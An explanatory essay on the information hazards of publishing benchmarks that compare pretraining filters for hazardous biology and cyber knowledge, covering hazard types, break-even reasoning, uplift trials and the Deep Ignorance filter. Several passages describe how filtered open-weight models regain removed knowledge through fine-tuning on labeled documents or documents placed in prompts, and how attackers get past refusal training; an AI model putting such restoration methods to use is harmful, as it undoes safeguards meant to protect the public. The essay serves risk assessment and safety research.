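# Information hazards in publishing benchmarks for filtering hazardous pretraining knowledge

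## What a filtering benchmark releases, and what an information hazard is

A pretraining data filter decides which documents to remove before a developer trains a language model from scratch. Most filters remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages. Some developers now also filter for safety, to keep the model from learning about subjects such as biological weapons or breaking into computers. A filtering benchmark would publicly compare these safety filters by having teams filter the same pool of text, then training and testing the resulting models in the same way. The obvious materials for this comparison include annotated dangerous documents and exam questions about dangerous subjects, which might help the people the filters are meant to stop.

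### Pretraining, and what a filter changes

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. After every batch, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions slightly better. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, chemistry, programming and a lot of trivia, because all of these make text easier to predict. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some requests.

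Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that refusal training and the screening of inputs and outputs leave the stored knowledge in the model, and a determined attacker can try to get past them. Filtering removes documents before training, so the model can learn their contents only from other documents that repeat them or by inference from related subjects. This limits what filtering can remove, since the same fact may appear in thousands of documents. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. They also call filtering a "blunt instrument" because it yields one model with one fixed set of abilities, and a developer who wants a second version for a vetted biology laboratory has to pay for a second training run.

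Most of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both good and harmful ends. Virology helps researchers create vaccines but could also help someone design a pathogen, and a person who understands a software flaw can patch it or exploit it. A safety filter therefore also removes knowledge that legitimate users could use.

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor how people use it and block uses it objects to. Nobody can do this once the weights are downloaded, and a user can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new text) until it stops refusing requests. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the non-profit group's filtering research, argues that even a model that no longer refuses anything is unlikely to help with a subject it knows nothing about. But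 an attacker can put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the model on the missing documents or pasting them into the prompt. For this reason, O'Brien (2026), the first author of that research, now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight safety.

### A data competition with a fixed recipe

Researchers already have a fair way to compare filters when the aim is a better model rather than a safer one. The benchmark in *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), called DCLM, holds everything constant except the data. Previously, researchers would propose a new training set and show that a model trained on it did well, but the models also differed in architecture, computing power and settings, so it was often unclear whether the data was responsible for the result.

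A participant picks one of five scales. The smallest uses a model with 412 million parameters, which takes about 26 hours to train on a single H100, a data-centre chip. The largest uses a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which takes about 7,300 H100-hours. The training data comes from a common pool of 200 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each scale has its own random portion of the pool, from 469 billion tokens up to 15.7 trillion. In the filtering track, the participant may select only from the pool, while a separate mixing track allows outside sources. The participant then trains a model on the selection, using standard code and settings for that scale, and runs it through up to 53 tests.

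For two of its three headline scores DCLM rescales accuracy on each test so that 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect result:

centered accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

For example, a hypothetical model that answers 40% of four-option questions correctly gets (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.2. The rescaling matters a good deal for hazardous knowledge because the best result a filter can achieve is a model that guesses.

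The small scales let teams without much money take part, but they are useful only if filters rank in roughly the same order on small models as on large ones. Li and colleagues tested this with ten datasets and found correlations of 0.885 and 0.919 between results at the two smallest scales and results at 7 billion parameters. They also found that, at 7 billion parameters, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ranged from 35% to 44% depending on details of the filtering model.

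*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares DCLM's quality filters with the unfiltered pool and finds that the unfiltered text can outperform the filtered text if the model is large enough and trained for long enough. An organiser should therefore not assume that a ranking from small models will hold for large ones. The result concerns quality filters, and it doesn't imply that safety filters stop working at scale.

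### The same competition for hazardous knowledge

A safety version could keep DCLM's pool, recipe and general tests, but it would need a second score for how well a filter keeps hazardous knowledge out of the model. The organiser has to rank filters on both this score and the model's performance on everything else, because a filter that deletes every page about biology would do very well at removing dangerous biology but would also remove the harmless material.

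Copying DCLM's openness would then mean releasing something like the following.

| Item | Closest thing in DCLM | Use in a safety benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Text pool | The Common Crawl pool | Every team starts from the same documents |
| Labeled hazardous documents: texts that experts or a model marked as containing the knowledge to remove | Examples of good and bad text for training quality classifiers | Teams build filters and count their mistakes |
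| Removed set: the documents a filter takes out | Whatever a quality filter discards | Reviewers see what a filter caught and what it wrongly deleted |
| Hazard classifier (a trained model that scores documents) or blocklist (terms that flag a document) | The quality classifier | Others reproduce and improve the filter |
| Capability probes, with answers: questions or tasks that measure hazardous knowledge or skill | The 53 tests | Teams score their own models |
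| Trained models | The released DCLM models | Others run new tests, or try to restore the missing knowledge |
| Scores | The benchmark results | Readers compare filters |

Li and colleagues released the DCLM benchmark, models and datasets together, and had little reason not to for quality filtering. In a safety version, releasing some of these items can reveal others, so they are harder to separate than the table suggests. An entry in DCLM's filtering track is a subset of a public pool, so anyone who has both can subtract the entry from the pool to obtain the removed documents, whether or not the organiser meant to publish them.

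### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, although that can also do harm. Bostrom classifies hazards in several ways, including by how the information travels, and four of the types in that classification fit the items above.

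A data hazard is a risk created by specific details. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In a filtering benchmark, the removed documents and the answer key to the capability probes pose this hazard to the extent that they contain usable technical detail. The unfiltered baseline model is also a potential data hazard because it may have learned some of the same detail.

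A general idea can be an idea hazard even without details, because someone with the skill can work out the rest. Sometimes just showing that something is possible encourages others to try it. Capability probes can pose this hazard even with the answers removed, because questions written by experts indicate which steps the experts think are decisive. Scores can also pose a little of this hazard, because if the baseline model does well on a hard task, readers learn that a model of that size can do it.

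Attention hazards are the information hazards an organiser is most likely to overlook. Bostrom says it is a mistake to defend a release on the grounds that all of its text was already on the web. Someone who wants to do harm faces a huge search among possible methods, and pointing to the potent ones shortens that search even when every page is public. Labels, removed sets and blocklists all do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pool holds 100 million documents and the labels mark 20,000 of them. Someone with the labels has 5,000 times fewer documents to search. How much this helps depends on whether they could have found the same pages with a search engine in an afternoon.

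Template hazards, where the risk comes from presenting something that others can imitate, apply less closely to benchmarks. Bostrom's examples are a firm's internal processes, which a competitor might copy, and a bad role model. The closest equivalent in a benchmark is a complete filtering pipeline, with its code, thresholds and trained classifier. Someone could run it unchanged and keep the documents it was built to discard.

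Withholding information is not always the safe choice. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the hidden information is valuable. For example, an organiser who publishes everything except one category of probes reveals which category worries them most.

Naming a hazard also does not establish how large it is. Bostrom says the paper does not try to settle how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of the information. The useful measure for a benchmark is uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm over what they could do with what is already available. A copy of a public web crawl gives almost no uplift, while labels on the same crawl might give some. The baseline for this comparison also changes. O'Brien recalls arguing in summer 2025 that a model with a search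 tool offered attackers limited uplift, since they could use the search tool themselves. By fall 2026 O'Brien considered this a misjudgement from the chatbot era, having got "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that automate experiments, despite already knowing how to code.

### The case for comparing filters in the open

The main reason to want the comparison despite these risks is that developers disclose very little about their filters. In the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI says in about a sentence that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing filters from GPT-4o. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that no developer described its method, the amount of data it removed or the measured effect on the model. Disclosure is still limited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) names personal data and sexual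 content among the things filtered, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future training. Stella Biderman, a co-author of the EleutherAI research, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and out of concern over copyright, neither of which is a worry about information hazards.

Public results on filtering conflict. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered biology text, and their models scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge adjacent to weapons work, while keeping their general abilities. A filtering study by Anthropic found a smaller effect, a drop from 33.7% to 30.8% on a test where guessing gives 25%. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports favorable results on cost and scale for filtering individual tokens, and finds that the labels need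 not be perfect. O'Brien described OpenAI's filtering results as negative, found them difficult to reconcile with the positive ones, and called for public and fully transparent research. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's filtered gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, and judged that it might be marginally ahead of other open-weight models. But they trained it with web browsing, so it could look up what the filter had removed, and the result is weak evidence about the filter by itself.

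The newest case is also ambiguous. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, having removed cyber-related data from its training. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3%, so the new model is still far better at this than its predecessor. However, the new model is a poor test of pretraining filters because Moonshot did not pretrain it from scratch on filtered text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3.

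These studies differ in subject, model, stage of training and test, and any of those differences might explain why they disagree. Li and colleagues made the same complaint about quality filtering before DCLM. A shared recipe would help a lot to resolve this problem, and to do so it would have to produce comparable scores. It is much harder to decide whether outsiders also need the labels, the classifiers and the probes.

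A search of preprints posted from September 2025 to December 2026 found no public competition in filtering hazardous knowledge, though a single search can't rule one out. Competitions in quality filtering are still in use. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) has an AI agent, Claude Code, compete on the filtering track of DataComp, DCLM's counterpart for pairs of images and text. The agent proposes a filter, sees its score after about four hours of computing on one chip, and revises the filter. The score is an average over 38 tests of general ability.

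## Judging whether a release would help someone do harm

An organiser deciding whether to publish part of a filtering benchmark has to estimate how much the release would help someone do harm, when nobody has yet had the chance to misuse it. This is easier to judge by asking separately who might misuse the item, what they can already get, what the release would save them, whether the organiser could take it back, and how much keeping it private would hold back research.

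### Five questions about an item

People who might misuse an item differ greatly in what they could do with it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, note that the same information can be hazardous if a rogue state knows it and harmless if a would-be bioterrorist does, because the terrorist may lack the money, equipment or hands-on skill to use it. But a state gains less from a release, since it can hire biologists to work the information out. Lewis and colleagues therefore think an easily rediscovered hazard is fairly safe to share when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, but risky when they are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have discovered it on their own.

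An organiser has to plan for misuse by both states and less-skilled actors. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report that Anthropic disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company associated significant dual-use research with "state actors of concern" and said that intent was difficult to determine. They also cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought the main threat from AI was that it lowers the barrier for less-skilled actors and states.

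These people can already use textbooks, search engines and whatever AI models are available to them, so the baseline needs a date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models judges that the models could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. Only vetted users get the version with looser safeguards. Such restrictions may not keep the baseline low for long. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put openly available models only four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025. Better models could make a list of dangerous documents less useful, because they can find the documents themselves, or more useful, because they can explain the documents to someone who couldn't otherwise follow them.

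A release can save an attacker the work of finding documents, selecting the few that matter, verifying that they are right, and combining pieces from different sources. An expert's label does part of the verifying. Lewis and colleagues compare combining information to solving a puzzle, where a piece is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are still unknown, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. For a filter trained on public web pages, the documents are often easy to find, and most of the possible uplift comes from selecting and verifying them. Labels might also save someone the work of collecting text to restore knowledge that a filter kept out of an open-weight model.

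An organiser can shut down a server or close an account, but cannot recall a file that people have downloaded. The estimate therefore has to cover everything people might later do with the file, including with tools that don't exist yet. Lewis and colleagues give the example of published genomes, which become more hazardous as DNA synthesis gets cheaper.

The loss to research from withholding an item is easy to overstate. It is the extra benefit that releasing the item would have over the best safer alternative, which is rarely to release nothing. If the organiser can publish scores and keep the labels private, researchers lose only what the labels would add to the scores, such as the chance for outsiders to check the labels for mistakes.

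### The break-even rule

Let B be the benefit of a release, H the harm of a successful attack, and Δp the amount by which the release raises the probability of that attack. The expected harm is Δp × H, so the release is worth making only if

Δp < B / H

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a set of labels is worth $10 million to researchers and the attack would do $1 trillion of harm. The benefit divided by the harm, B / H, is then 1 in 100,000. If releasing the labels would add more than that to the probability of the attack, the organiser should withhold them.

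This is a demanding threshold. If 100 people (also an invented number) seriously attempt such an attack during the life of the labels, the release stops being worthwhile once the labels raise each person's chance of success by more than about 1 in 10 million on average. The limit also applies to all the releases combined, so an organiser who approves the labels, the classifier and the probes separately, each just under the limit, has gone well over it in total. Someone who has all three may also be able to do more with them together than separately.

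The threshold also depends heavily on H. For an attack that would do 10 billion dollars of harm, the threshold is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times looser. If a release could contribute to several kinds of attack, the organiser should add up Δp × H for all of them and compare the sum with B. The rule still gives a dollar of harm from a catastrophe the same weight as a dollar of benefit from research, and many people would want a stricter rule.

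### A probability nobody can measure

No experiment could establish that a release falls below 1 in 100,000. If researchers gave an item to n people and none succeeded in the dangerous task, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would therefore take some 300,000 people, and detecting a difference that small between two groups would take far more. The largest public trial in a physical laboratory had 153 participants. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), who reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, calculated afterwards that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

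A bigger trial would still leave most of Δp unmeasured, because Δp depends on how many people would try, how many would get hold of materials, and how many the police would stop. Researchers also cannot let anyone carry out an attack to see whether it works.

Calculating the probability from assumptions doesn't avoid this problem. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it. For example, suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a release adds 1 in 10 million to the probability of harm, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it adds 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the example threshold of 1 in 100,000, although the reviewer's most likely value is a hundred times below it. Nearly all of the expected harm comes from the possibility that the reviewer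 has misunderstood something.

Reviewers therefore mostly use structured judgement. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* describes a framework from a US National Academies study that the Department of Defense and other agencies requested in 2016. The framework considers four factors: how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and how far others could mitigate the harm. It helps reviewers rank concerns and spot the bottlenecks that a new development removes, but it doesn't produce a probability.

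Another approach is to set a threshold large enough to measure. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) does this for an Amazon-led study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack planning. It counts uplift as material only if it is statistically significant and covers at least 10% of the scoring scale. On a scale of estimated success, that is ten percentage points per attempt, far more than 1 in 100,000. Such a trial can show that a release is dangerous, but a negative result can't show that the release passes the break-even rule.

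An organiser can compare forms of release without knowing Δp. If one form gives researchers most of the benefit of another but saves an attacker much less work, it is the better choice under almost any estimate of Δp.

### The cases for caution and for openness

Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, argues for caution largely because a single well-meaning scientist can irreversibly release a technological hazard. Esvelt extends this caution to information that is already public, because every new citation makes the dangerous details a little easier to find, and deliberately omits the citations from one paragraph of the article for that reason. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard, and it would count against most published labels.

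The risk of an irreversible release grows when several groups hold similar material. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If each group decides independently, the material comes out as soon as one of them judges it safe, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic judgement rather than the typical one. Suppose ten laboratories hold similar labels that none should release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that each group give weight to what the others have concluded, and sometimes hold back even when its own judgement favours release.

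The 65% is an upper bound, because the laboratories read the same papers and would tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors coincided completely, the chance would fall to 10%. Deferring to the others also works badly in a field where most people are too cautious.

People who favour openness usually start from what is already available. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond existing technology such as search engines, after allowing for existing defences. They found that much of the research on misuse did not make this comparison. Applied to a benchmark, their approach requires anyone who wants to withhold a classifier to say which attacker it would help, what that attacker would use otherwise, and which defences the attacker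 would still face.

Secrecy can also hurt the people trying to prevent harm. Lewis and colleagues describe a case from 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed not to neutralise. The researchers withheld the genetic sequence because no antitoxin existed, which also limited the number of groups that could work on one. When other laboratories obtained the organism, their results contradicted the claims about antitoxins and about how different the sequence was. Secrecy had delayed the discovery of these errors, and labelling errors in a filtering benchmark could also go undetected if nobody outside can check the labels.

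Both sides agree that a release should be judged by its marginal uplift, meaning the help it adds beyond what is already available, but they disagree about who has to prove it when there is no evidence. Kapoor and colleagues put much of the burden on the person who claims a risk, while Lewis and colleagues treat missing evidence as a reason to hold back. The cautious view is stronger for anything an organiser would distribute as a file, because the release can't be undone. That argument has little force for an item the organiser can switch off.

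### Publication disputes

In September 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that a laboratory in the Netherlands had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in a mammal model. A second team, under Yoshihiro Kawaoka, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. The US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended against publishing the two papers, influenza researchers declared a moratorium, and governments and the World Health Organization met to discuss the issue. The board later accepted revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012.

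The dispute over horsepox began when researchers assembled the virus, a relative of smallpox, from commercially supplied DNA and, in 2018, published their method. Applying the five questions to the two cases reveals different problems in each.

| Question | H5N1 influenza | Horsepox |
|---|---|---|
| Who might misuse it | Someone with a virology laboratory | Groups that can assemble DNA, though most would have to buy the pieces |
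| What they could already get | Every mutation existed in natural strains, but not all in one strain | Specialists knew it was possible, having assembled far larger genomes |
| What publication saved them | Combining | Verifying, and noticing the possibility at all once the press had explained it |
| Could anyone take it back | No, and Fouchier had already described the work in public | No |
| What withholding would cost | Surveillance teams would not know which mutations to look for | Less, because a vaccine result could have appeared without the virus's origin |

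The H5N1 papers had the better case for publication, because the people watching for dangerous strains needed some of the content, such as a list of mutations to watch for. It is not obvious that they also needed a full account of the experiment. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, an editorial from 2023, says the field never resolved the controversy.

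The researchers who synthesised horsepox said that one benefit was showing it could be done. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* rejects that justification because it would also justify creating almost any new pandemic risk to show that the risk exists. Esvelt makes the more practical objection that other experts, had they known about the plan, could have suggested safer ways to get the same benefits, such as assembling a similarly sized virus without an especially deadly relative. A benchmark organiser faces a similar choice between demonstrating a filter on the most dangerous subject and on a safer one.

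### What the uplift trials found

Several recent trials have measured whether AI helps people with dangerous or closely related tasks. They compare people using AI and the internet with people using the internet alone, so they do not directly test the effect of releasing a benchmark. However, their control groups show how far people get with public text.

Hong and colleagues ran their trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models, without the models' safety classifiers, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence, against 5 of 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better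 on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated the improvement on a typical task at 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

These results were surprising because experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. Models were also already beating most specialists on written tests. METR (2026), an account by one of the trial's researchers, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A much smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also found little difference, as only one more participant finished with AI than without it.

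The effect is much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. After adjustment, AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). UK AISI similarly reports that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol (2.8 to 7.9).

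The planning study by Gupta and colleagues was the largest, with 527 participants who had limited training in the relevant science. One group wrote attack plans using only public tools, another used a pre-release model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. Uplift counted as material only if it appeared in both new and revised plans, which happened only for radiological attacks. Uplift was smallest for biology. Amazon then changed the model, and it fell below the thresholds when retested.

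The results disagree partly because they measure different things. Answering a question, writing a protocol and keeping cells alive for weeks require different skills, and a study that defines uplift strictly will find less of it. The laboratory result is also dated. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the transcripts and notebooks from the trial by Hong and colleagues for a step where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, only 12 of whom succeeded, so hands-on skill looked like the obstacle. But only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%. Many of the others had failed at a step they could have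 solved on a laptop, often after bad advice from a model, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

The internet-only groups give some reassurance about publishing raw text in a benchmark. Novices who could search the whole web for eight weeks mostly failed in the laboratory, so another copy of some public pages is unlikely to have helped them much. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on this in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, because they think the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. An organiser should worry more about people who already have those skills than about novices like those in the trial.

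Finding the right source seems to be more valuable than having raw text. In the one task set where AI gave no advantage, Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper. The internet-only group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. They attribute this result to participants having to read the paper but not search for it. If so, much of AI's help on the other tasks may have been in finding and selecting the right source, which a good set of labels would also help with.

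The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one task set, the researchers accidentally left out part of the prompt for the human participants, and some models refused to answer. A fairly inexpensive direct test would give two groups the same collection of documents on a harmless technical subject, give only one group the labels, and measure how much faster or better that group solves a problem. None of the trials described here did this, so reviewers can only guess how much labels help, which is the most important number for judging their release.

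### Who reviews a release, and how they settle disagreements

Review does the most good before the hazardous item exists. Esvelt proposes that experts from different fields, without conflicts of interest, review risky research plans in confidence before the experiments start. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a weakness to demonstrate it with as few steps as possible towards an actual hazard. A benchmark's reviewers should therefore see the plan for labeling documents before anyone labels them. They may decide that the comparison needs fewer labels, or labels on a different subject.

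The trial by Hong and colleagues is a precedent for having a panel review a release. Its advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts advised on the design, assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, an arrangement that an organiser might prefer to avoid. The WMDP team also sought expert and legal review before releasing its questions. A panel for a filtering benchmark also needs someone who builds filters, because a biosecurity expert may not know which materials the research doesn't need. Teams competing in the benchmark should not vote on its release.

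Reviewers should first answer the five questions alone and in writing. If they start with a discussion, the most confident person is likely to set everyone's estimate, and the organiser loses the benefit of several independent ones. Once the answers are written, reviewers can compare them. Two reviewers may disagree because one has a state programme in mind and the other a student, and discussion can settle that. They may also disagree about how quickly someone could find the same documents with a search engine, in which case it would help to spend an afternoon timing searches on a harmless subject.

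Reviewers will still disagree about some items. Letting any one reviewer block a release is too strict, because if seven reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe item, they will block it about 52% of the time. A simple majority is too lenient for a file that nobody can withdraw. A reasonable compromise is to require a large majority, perhaps six of seven, for irreversible releases and a simple majority for anything the organiser can withdraw. When a proposal fails, the panel should vote on the next safer form of the item, since the organiser can widen access later but can't narrow it.

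The unilateralist's curse applies between organisations too, so the panel should ask other groups with similar material, in confidence, whether they have declined to publish it and why. The organiser should also agree in advance to follow the panel's decision. The H5N1 board could only advise, and did so after the research was finished and partly public. Each decision to withhold an item needs a review date, perhaps a year away, because the item's value to an attacker and the tools available to that attacker will have changed by then.

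## Releasing labeled hazardous documents

Labels on a public web crawl add no new text, but they point readers to the hazardous documents, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom described. The labeled documents can also be used to train a filtered open-weight model on the subject it is missing. Someone who retrains a model this way doesn't have to read and understand the documents, as someone searching with the labels would.

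Retraining is mostly a risk for models outside the benchmark. The benchmark's own models are small, and if the organiser publishes an unfiltered one for comparison, nobody gains much by restoring knowledge to a filtered one. But someone could use the labels just as well to retrain a far more capable open-weight model whose developer had filtered out the same subject.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

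*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the fullest public account of this kind of filtering. It first appeared online in August 2025 and then at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The researchers started from the labeled documents that accompany WMDP-Bio: 24,453 scientific papers that experts had selected as containing proxy knowledge (related to biological weapons but much less dangerous) and 66,360 papers on general biology.

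Their filter has two stages. The first is a plain text search for terms on a blocklist, which takes little compute and runs on ordinary processors. To build the blocklist, they had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extract technical terms from the expert-selected papers, and they kept 6,178 of them. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the pool without further checks, and 91.58% of the pretraining documents fell below this threshold.

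The second stage is a hazard classifier built on a small model, ModernBERT-Large. It reads only the documents that the blocklist caught and returns the ones it scores as harmless. The researchers trained it on 198,184 documents. Nearly all the expert labels were on scientific papers, but a web crawl contains every kind of writing, so they also had a model rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and articles, and had Llama label about 75,000 web pages. Building and running both stages added 0.83% to the computing needed to train a model.

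They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a version of the DCLM web data with duplicates removed, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more science and more worked instructions. The models differed only in the filter. The "strong" filter used the blocklist alone throughout and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens but added the classifier for the last 50 billion. An "extra weak" filter used both stages throughout, with the classifier set to remove only what it scored above 0.5. EleutherAI lists the scores on its page for the models:

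| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, no options shown | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Extra weak | 0.94% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% |
| Weak | 8.42% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong | 8.42% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

Guessing gives 25% on both versions of WMDP-Bio, and the multiple-choice version leaves out questions that models could answer by shortcuts. With the weak and strong filters, the models scored close to chance when they had to judge each answer separately, and 9 or 10 points above chance when they could compare the options. With the extra weak filter, they scored about 4 and 13 points above chance, respectively. Filtering barely reduced the models' general knowledge.

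The extra weak filter's results matter most for deciding whether to release labels. The filter removed 1% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth as many as the strong filter, but produced about 60% of the strong filter's reduction in the average WMDP-Bio score. Much of what the models learned about the subject apparently came from that 1%, and a precise set of labels would identify those documents.

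### The price of putting the knowledge back

To test whether filtering withstands further training, the researchers trained the filtered models on the expert-selected papers for about 305 million tokens. The models' scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. The researchers ran the same test on an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles the model's processing of a subject. Its score soon returned to the level of the unprotected model. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the subject, so an attacker who wants to restore the knowledge needs relevant documents.

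*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that 300 million tokens is not much. Anyone equipped to retrain a model for a hundred steps could run thousands more for very little money. The researchers think the real obstacle may be getting good data. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and the *Deep Ignorance* researchers estimate that an attacker's collection might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Truly dangerous documents would be harder to collect than proxy documents. The researchers don't know how much less effective a cheaply made collection would be.

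The computing costs very little by comparison, so an organiser who publishes good labels is giving away the expensive part. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that one of these retraining runs costs about $50 for someone who already has the papers. It calls this the cost of reversing the filter, which slightly overstates the result, since the models in the test never caught up with the unfiltered one. Even if the papers accounted for only a tenth of WMDP's budget, they cost 400 times as much as the run.

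But I expect this gap to shrink, because labels are getting cheaper. The same researchers got 75,000 of their labels from Llama without paying an expert to read each page, and newer models should do that job better. The argument about data also doesn't cover a release of the whole removed set, because the researchers never retrained a model on it. If those documents are of average length, they contain around 42 billion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as the test used. In its summary of *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI says it doesn't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good data and hopes it will be enough against "data-scarce actors". O'Brien now worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering.

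An attacker with the right documents may not need to retrain a filtered model. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of expert-selected papers. When they put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract. An attacker could therefore use a labeled set to supply documents in a filtered model's prompt as well as to retrain it.

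### What EleutherAI released, and what others could rebuild

EleutherAI published most of its materials for *Deep Ignorance*. The public collection contains 18 models, including the unfiltered one, and both original text pools, with 410 million and 89 million documents. The filtering code is also public. The group withheld the filtered pretraining data out of caution, although the project dealt only with proxy knowledge. It had to withhold the documents that passed the filter as well as the ones it removed, because anyone could identify the removed documents by comparing those that passed with the full public pool.

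The collection includes neither the blocklist nor the trained classifier, but the paper explains how the researchers made both and prints a sample of 100 blocklist terms. Anyone who had the original blocklist could rebuild the 8.42% subset exactly by running a text search over the public pool, and others could get a similar set by following the paper's method. The full two-stage filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost around $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour.

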